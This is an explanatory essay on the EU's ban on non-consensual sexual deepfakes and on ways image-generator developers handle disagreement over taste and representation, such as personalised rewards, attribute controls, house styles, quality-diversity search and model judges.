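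The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI prohibits AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, videos or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activity without that person's consent (summarised by the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). A second prohibition covers child sexual abuse material. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), and the bans started to apply on 2 December (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026).

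The ban applies no matter how beautiful an image is, but the law does not require a provider to guarantee that no prohibited image will ever appear. According to the regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose and scope, a provider may not offer a system intended for making the prohibited material. The ban also applies to other systems if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

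The recitals list data cleaning, refusal training, and content classification and filtering among the possible safeguards. To be adequate, safeguards must match the state of the art and either prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. The recitals don't give a percentage, so providers, regulators and courts will have to decide what is sufficient. Providers must also act when they learn that people are getting around the safeguards.

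For users, the ban depends on purpose and does not cover accidental generation. The recitals also leave room for testers to generate child sexual abuse material when checking whether a system complies, where national law provides a defence. Consequentialists would welcome this exception because it allows a few violations under controlled conditions to prevent many more.

The legislators weighed competing interests once, when they wrote the rule. In the recitals, they accept that the ban interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, and argue that its narrow scope keeps the interference proportionate. A weighted sum repeats the weighing for every image, with an aesthetic score as the competing interest.

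The ban leaves out much of what people object to, including realistic pictures that show partial nudity without revealing intimate parts. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* reports that the pictures of real people that caused the outrage over Grok included one of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini. The ban would probably still allow that picture. It would probably also allow a picture of an invented doctor who loses some of her clothing when a system raises an aesthetic score, because she is not an identifiable person. Developers who object to such images have to set their own limits.

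Breaking the ban can lead to fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The Brussels Times reports that the European Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. UA.News, relaying a Politico report, cites a German think tank's finding that nine of the ten most popular websites for digitally undressing people were still accessible in the EU on the day the ban took effect. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed authorities to enforce it.

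## What can be done when people disagree about the values?

Lawmakers could ban sexualised deepfakes because few people defend them. People disagree much more about whether a portrait of a doctor should be sombre or cheerful, and about how many of the doctors in generated images should be women. A developer who trains an image generator to maximise a single score decides both questions for every user.

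Krea, a company that makes image generators, thinks averaging is the wrong response to differences in taste. The blog post *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) quotes Krea's team imagining one user who loves fashion photography and another who likes minimalist drawings. Suppose these users rate three pictures out of 10.

| Picture | First user | Second user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion photograph | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
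| Minimalist drawing | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Glossy illustration | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Training on the average rating favours the glossy illustration, which is neither user's first choice. Giving each user their own favourite would raise the average from 6 to 9.

Several methods avoid imposing one score on everybody. They differ in who makes the decision and in what a program still has to measure.

| Method | Who decides | What a program still measures |
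|---|---|---|
| Personal reward | The user, through past choices | How well a picture fits those choices |
| Separate controls | The user, by setting each attribute | The level of each attribute |
| House taste | The developer, openly | How well a picture fits that taste |
| Quality-diversity search | Whoever chooses the features | The features, and quality among similar items |
| Written criteria | Whoever writes them | Whether a picture meets them, in a model's judgement |

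### Learning one person's taste

*Personalize at Test Time*, which tested personal rewards on Pick-a-Pic users, gives each user their own weights on existing reward models:

personal reward = λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂ + …

A few choices by a user can considerably narrow the range of possible weights. Suppose a reward for detail has weight λ and a reward for colour has weight 1 − λ. If the user picks a picture that scores 1 higher on detail and 0.5 lower on colour than the alternative, λ must be more than 1/3. If the same user rejects a picture that scores 0.5 higher on detail and 1 lower on colour, λ must be less than 2/3.

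The method first recovered the tastes of simulated users whose weights the researchers knew. For both simulated and real users, combining rewards with fitted weights represented preferences better than the best single reward. But a combination can only reflect qualities that the existing reward models measure. If every model scores a cheerful face above a sad one, no mixture with positive weights will rank the sad face higher.

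The gain from personalisation may be small. In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026), a personalised predictor picked the user's preferred image 66.3% of the time, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3. The personalised predictor also beat HPSv3 at predicting the population's opinion, so part of its two-point lead may come from better general prediction. Comparing the same predictor with and without information about the user would separate the two effects.

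*Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes a model that infers from a user's past choices which qualities the user cares about, then evaluates new pictures by those qualities. It needs no extra training for each user. Because the model puts the qualities into words, a user could in principle read and correct them.

Such corrections would be useful because past choices can be a poor guide to what someone wants now. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025) point out in *AttriCtrl* that a person's taste changes with mood, context and task. Someone who chose a picture of a cheerful doctor for a hospital's party invitation may want a sombre one for an article about exhaustion.

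All three personal rewards describe individuals. A developer could pool the choices of a community's members in the same way, but the pooled reward would again average over their differences. Taylor and colleagues mention that comparing a language model's values with national surveys can similarly hide differences within a culture. Someone also has to decide who belongs to the community and whose choices to collect. Good results for individuals therefore don't show that a pooled reward would serve a community.

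### Setting attributes directly

AttriCtrl lets users set brightness, detail, realism and safety, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Users choose these levels directly instead of weighting rewards as they do with ParetoSlider, so they can ask for a dark picture without needing a reward for darkness.

| Attribute | Measure |
|---|---|
| Brightness | The average brightness of the pixels |
| Detail | The entropy of the grey levels, −Σ p_k log p_k, where p_k is the share of pixels with grey level k |
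| Realism | CLIP's similarity score for a description of a photograph, minus its score for a description of a cartoon or artwork |
| Safety | How far CLIP's similarity score for unsafe content falls below a threshold |

The program ranks each measurement among a balanced set of training images, so a brightness of 0.7 means the image is brighter than about 70% of them. A small network turns the chosen number into 32 extra pieces of input and adds them to the prompt, without changing the image generator.

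A measure of a single attribute can still be invalid. A smooth gradient from black to white can use all 256 grey levels equally and so get the maximum score for detail, log 256 or about 5.5. A fine engraving in pure black and white can score at most log 2, or about 0.7.

In a study, ten participants compared sequences of pictures in which one attribute was supposed to increase steadily. They chose AttriCtrl's sequence as the most natural 86% of the time. They chose the best alternative, which added phrases such as "make it brighter" to the prompt, 7% of the time.

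The numerical settings were much less precise. The average gap between the requested level and the measured one was 0.21 for brightness, 0.25 for realism, 0.30 for safety and 0.36 for detail. The two text-based methods in the comparison had larger gaps. But if the requests were spread evenly from 0 to 1, a generator that ignored them and always produced 0.5 would be off by only 0.25 on average. The controls seem to move pictures in the right direction, but a user who requests 0.7 can't rely on getting that level.

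Chen, Duan and colleagues recommend that administrators set safety to its maximum and prevent ordinary users from changing it. Guo and colleagues approve of letting administrators adjust safety for different age groups, because this helps separate harmful content from content that a developer merely dislikes. They also note that AttriCtrl doesn't cover deliberate ugliness.

However, the safety control's 50,000 safe training images all came from the prompt "A person wearing clothes", so the control may handle nudity better than a degrading caricature of someone fully dressed.

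### A declared house taste

Krea and Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1 Krea on 31 July 2025, according to The Decoder's *BFL and Krea release FLUX.1 Krea*. Krea's team trained the generator towards their own taste because they thought that mixing tastes produces a compromise that satisfies nobody. They argued that large and varied data do help with spelling and anatomy, where there is a right answer.

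Krea used hand-picked images and its own preference judgements. Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea* reports that fewer than a million carefully chosen images worked better than larger collections of mixed quality. Public preference data tended to introduce symmetry, soft textures and bland compositions. FLUX.1 Krea outperformed other Flux models on Guo and colleagues' altered captions, which is weak evidence for this approach.

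A house taste is easier to recognise as someone's opinion than a score presented as a measure of human preference. But it helps users only if they can choose among several house tastes. In the example of the three pictures, a generator that made only fashion photographs would get an average rating of 5.5, which is worse than the compromise. The average reaches 9 only if someone else offers a generator for minimalist drawings. If one company dominated the market, its house taste could suit even fewer people than an average would.

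Krea designed its Krea 2 image generator to produce a wide range of styles. In its launch post, Krea (2026) complains that most image models default to something "polished, safe, and nice". In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues explain that they used aesthetic scores to remove only extremely poor pictures from the early training data, and didn't give high-scoring pictures extra weight. People inside the company who knew the model's quirks supplied the human preference judgements. But the main reward in the last stage of training was a general aesthetic score, fitted with the Bradley–Terry model.

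Krea also had to reward variety explicitly. Krea 2 includes a language model that expands short prompts into detailed ones, and training it on image rewards can make it settle on one safe style. The team added a reward for visual differences within each group of pictures. When the weight of this reward became too small, the pictures quickly became less varied, so the team kept it throughout training. The report gives no figures for this effect. Visual variety doesn't guarantee variety in the people depicted, since a hundred pictures of male doctors can differ in lighting, style and background.

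### Keeping the best of each kind

Game developers use programs to create levels, weapons, quests and other content, and players expect this content to be good and varied. *Procedural Content Generation through Quality Diversity* (Gravina, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019) attributes the backlash against the 2016 game *No Man's Sky* partly to a lack of visible variety in its worlds.

Quality-diversity search looks for a collection of good items that differ from one another. One version, MAP-Elites, works as follows:

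1. A designer chooses some features and divides their possible values into a grid of cells.
2. The program makes random items, measures their features and quality, and puts each one in the matching cell.
3. If a cell already contains an item, the program keeps whichever has the higher quality.
4. The program picks stored items, alters or combines them, and puts the results through the same steps, many times over.

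Suppose the program has made six dungeon levels.

| Level | Enemies | Layout | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Few | Single path | 0.9 |
| B | Few | Single path | 0.8 |
| C | Few | Branching | 0.6 |
| D | Many | Single path | 0.4 |
| E | Many | Branching | 0.5 |
| F | Few | Branching | 0.7 |

Level A beats B, and F beats C, which leaves this archive:

| | Single path | Branching |
|---|---|---|
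| Few enemies | A (0.9) | F (0.7) |
| Many enemies | D (0.4) | E (0.5) |

If the program had kept the four best levels overall, it would have kept A, B, F and C, which all have few enemies. The archive keeps D even though B scores twice as high. If the program later alters D and gets a level of the same kind with a quality of 0.6, the new level replaces D.

Level D survives because it competes only with similar levels, not because it gets extra points for being unusual. Designers who disagree about how many enemies a dungeon should have can therefore leave the question open. They still have to agree on which features define the grid and what makes one level better than another in the same cell.

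Some cells may stay empty because features depend on one another. One grid sorted scenes from *Super Mario Bros* by the actions a player uses. It had no scene in which the player kills an enemy without jumping, because the game doesn't allow it.

Researchers have applied quality-diversity methods to Mario scenes, dungeons and decks for the card game *Hearthstone*, but they usually measure quality by criteria such as whether a level is playable. *The Procedural Content Generation Benchmark* (Khalifa, Gallotta and colleagues, 2025) reports quality, diversity and control separately for 12 game-related tasks. If 20 of 100 levels are playable, quality is 20%, however varied the levels are. The benchmark's first tests compared a random generator with two ordinary evolutionary methods, so they don't show whether quality-diversity search does better. Most of its criteria also measure whether content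 works rather than whether people enjoy it.

A developer could use the same kind of grid for portraits of doctors, with a cell for each combination of gender and age. If an aesthetic score gave every picture of a man an extra 0.2, the bonus would no longer matter, because pictures of men would compete only with other pictures of men. A score that favours attractive faces would still fill every cell with attractive doctors. If the program showed one picture from each cell, every combination would appear equally often, so the person who designs the grid would be choosing a target distribution, perhaps without realising it.

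### Asking a model to apply written criteria

People can describe their taste in words instead of collecting examples of it. *Evolving to the Aesthetics of a Vision-Language Model* (Krol and McCormack, 2026) tested two ways of doing this with a professional artist, whose software makes abstract line drawings from 17 adjustable settings. An evolutionary program produced new drawings by combining and altering the settings of high-ranking ones.

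The first scorer, CLIP-IQA, judges each drawing separately using two opposite descriptions. If s₁ and s₂ are CLIP's similarity scores for the drawing with "good design" and "bad design", the drawing's score is

exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)).

The second method gives a vision-language model two drawings and a prompt that the artist wrote. The model describes both drawings, gives a reason and picks one or declares a draw. An Elo-like rating system turns the results into a ranking.

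The artist made 1,500 comparisons among 100 drawings to test both methods. The figures below for shared drawings are calculated from the published overlap scores.

| | CLIP-IQA | Pairwise judge |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the artist | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Drawings shared with the artist's top 20 | About 9 | About 9 |
| Drawings shared with the artist's top 10 | About 1 | About 1 |
| Time to rank 100 drawings | Under 1 second | About 16 minutes |

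Both methods had a high overall correlation but were poor at finding the artist's favourites. On average, a random selection of ten drawings would also share one with the artist's top ten. The collection included many messy, randomly generated drawings, so much of the correlation may come from the methods telling those apart from structured ones.

The pairwise judge was slow because 100 drawings make 4,950 pairs. Using half the pairs lowered the correlation only to 0.79, and using a tenth lowered it to 0.75. The evolutionary program handled 26 drawings at a time by default. These make 325 pairs, which would take about a minute to judge at the same speed.

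The artist preferred the slower method because it gave more control. Asking CLIP-IQA for an "insect-like form" made little visible difference, whereas the pairwise judge guided the program towards designs that resembled butterflies. The judge also tended to favour drawings that became too dark and dense, even when prompted to avoid them. The study involved only one artist, so it shows that the two methods can feel very different to use, but not which one most artists would prefer.

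The pairwise judge's correlation with the artist fell to 0.64 without the instruction to describe the drawings and give a reason. This is better evidence about how to ask for a judgement than about whether a model can apply someone's principles. The artist's most successful prompt told the model to act as an experienced critic of abstract art, which left most of the aesthetic standards to the model.

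Rubrics are more specific, because they divide a judgement into separate requirements. Lee, Millon and colleagues use one for each prompt when training Krea 2. For "a tired doctor in a dark corridor", a judge might check that the picture shows a doctor, that the doctor looks tired and that the corridor is dark. The rubric then rewards darkness, which a general aesthetic score might penalise. Krea uses these rubrics to check whether a picture follows the prompt, and uses the learned aesthetic score to assess beauty. Their report doesn't compare training with and without rubrics, so it is unclear how much they help.

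Who should write the criteria depends on what they govern. In Krea's rubrics, the requirements come from the prompt, and an artist is the obvious person to describe their own taste. But a principle such as "depict people respectfully" affects people who will never see the prompt, so they have good reason to help write it and to check examples of how the judge applies it. Examples matter because people can agree on a word like "respectfully" or "fairly" while disagreeing about what it means. A more specific rule, such as "male and female doctors should be doing comparable work", is easier to check and to dispute.

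### Who decides how other people appear?

Letting each user choose works better for matters of taste than for how people are represented. Someone who asks for a gloomy landscape mainly affects their own picture, but a picture of a doctor can affect how viewers think of doctors and of the group the doctor seems to belong to.

Suppose 1,000 users each make the same number of pictures of doctors. If 900 of them choose a setting that makes 90% of the doctors men, and the other 100 choose equal numbers of men and women, 86% of the doctors overall are men. Every user gets what they asked for, but women who work as doctors and people who later come across the pictures have no say in the result.

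A personal reward could have the same effect without anyone choosing it. If a user tends to pick pictures of White men, the reward may learn that tendency along with the user's taste in lighting. Developers could reduce the problem by training the reward only on pairs of pictures that show similar people.

Guo and colleagues argue that fairness researchers usually assume one correct target, with equal shares for every group, whereas an aesthetic system should follow its user's preferences. Their account of fairness is too simple, because researchers don't all accept equal shares. But disagreement about the target doesn't mean that each user should set it alone, because the combined result of their choices affects everyone.

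Defenders of personal choice can reply that users often have good reasons to specify who appears. A novelist who asks for an elderly male doctor is illustrating a character rather than making a claim about the profession. This is a strong reason to follow explicit requests, within limits on harm. It doesn't determine what a model should show by default for a prompt such as "a doctor", but a developer can at least publish that default, explain it and consult the people it affects.

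Asking the people depicted won't produce a single answer, because members of a group disagree with one another and nobody automatically speaks for all of them. Giving every depicted person a veto would also rule out most satire. People who are depicted seem to have a claim to be consulted about defaults and limits, but not a right to approve every picture.

Taste and representation are also hard to separate. Brightening a portrait can lighten the person's skin, and a preference for smooth textures can remove signs of age. Taylor and colleagues argue that aesthetics is itself a matter of cultural representation because it affects whose art counts as good. They want developers to replace universal measures of beauty with descriptive and pluralistic ones. For example, a developer could report which group of raters liked a picture instead of calling it "high quality".

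Some groups may want less representation in training data. Taylor and colleagues caution that greater "inclusion" in the data could worsen the harms of image generators. One reason is that a generator trained on more pictures of a group can probably draw its members more convincingly, which helps people who make fakes as well as people who make respectful portraits. Taylor and colleagues also cite earlier research that found hate speech in many captions in LAION's collections, which came from the web. Adding more pictures of a group from similar sources could teach a generator more insults about that group. Counting who appears in the generated pictures wouldn't show whether the people in the training data had agreed to be there.
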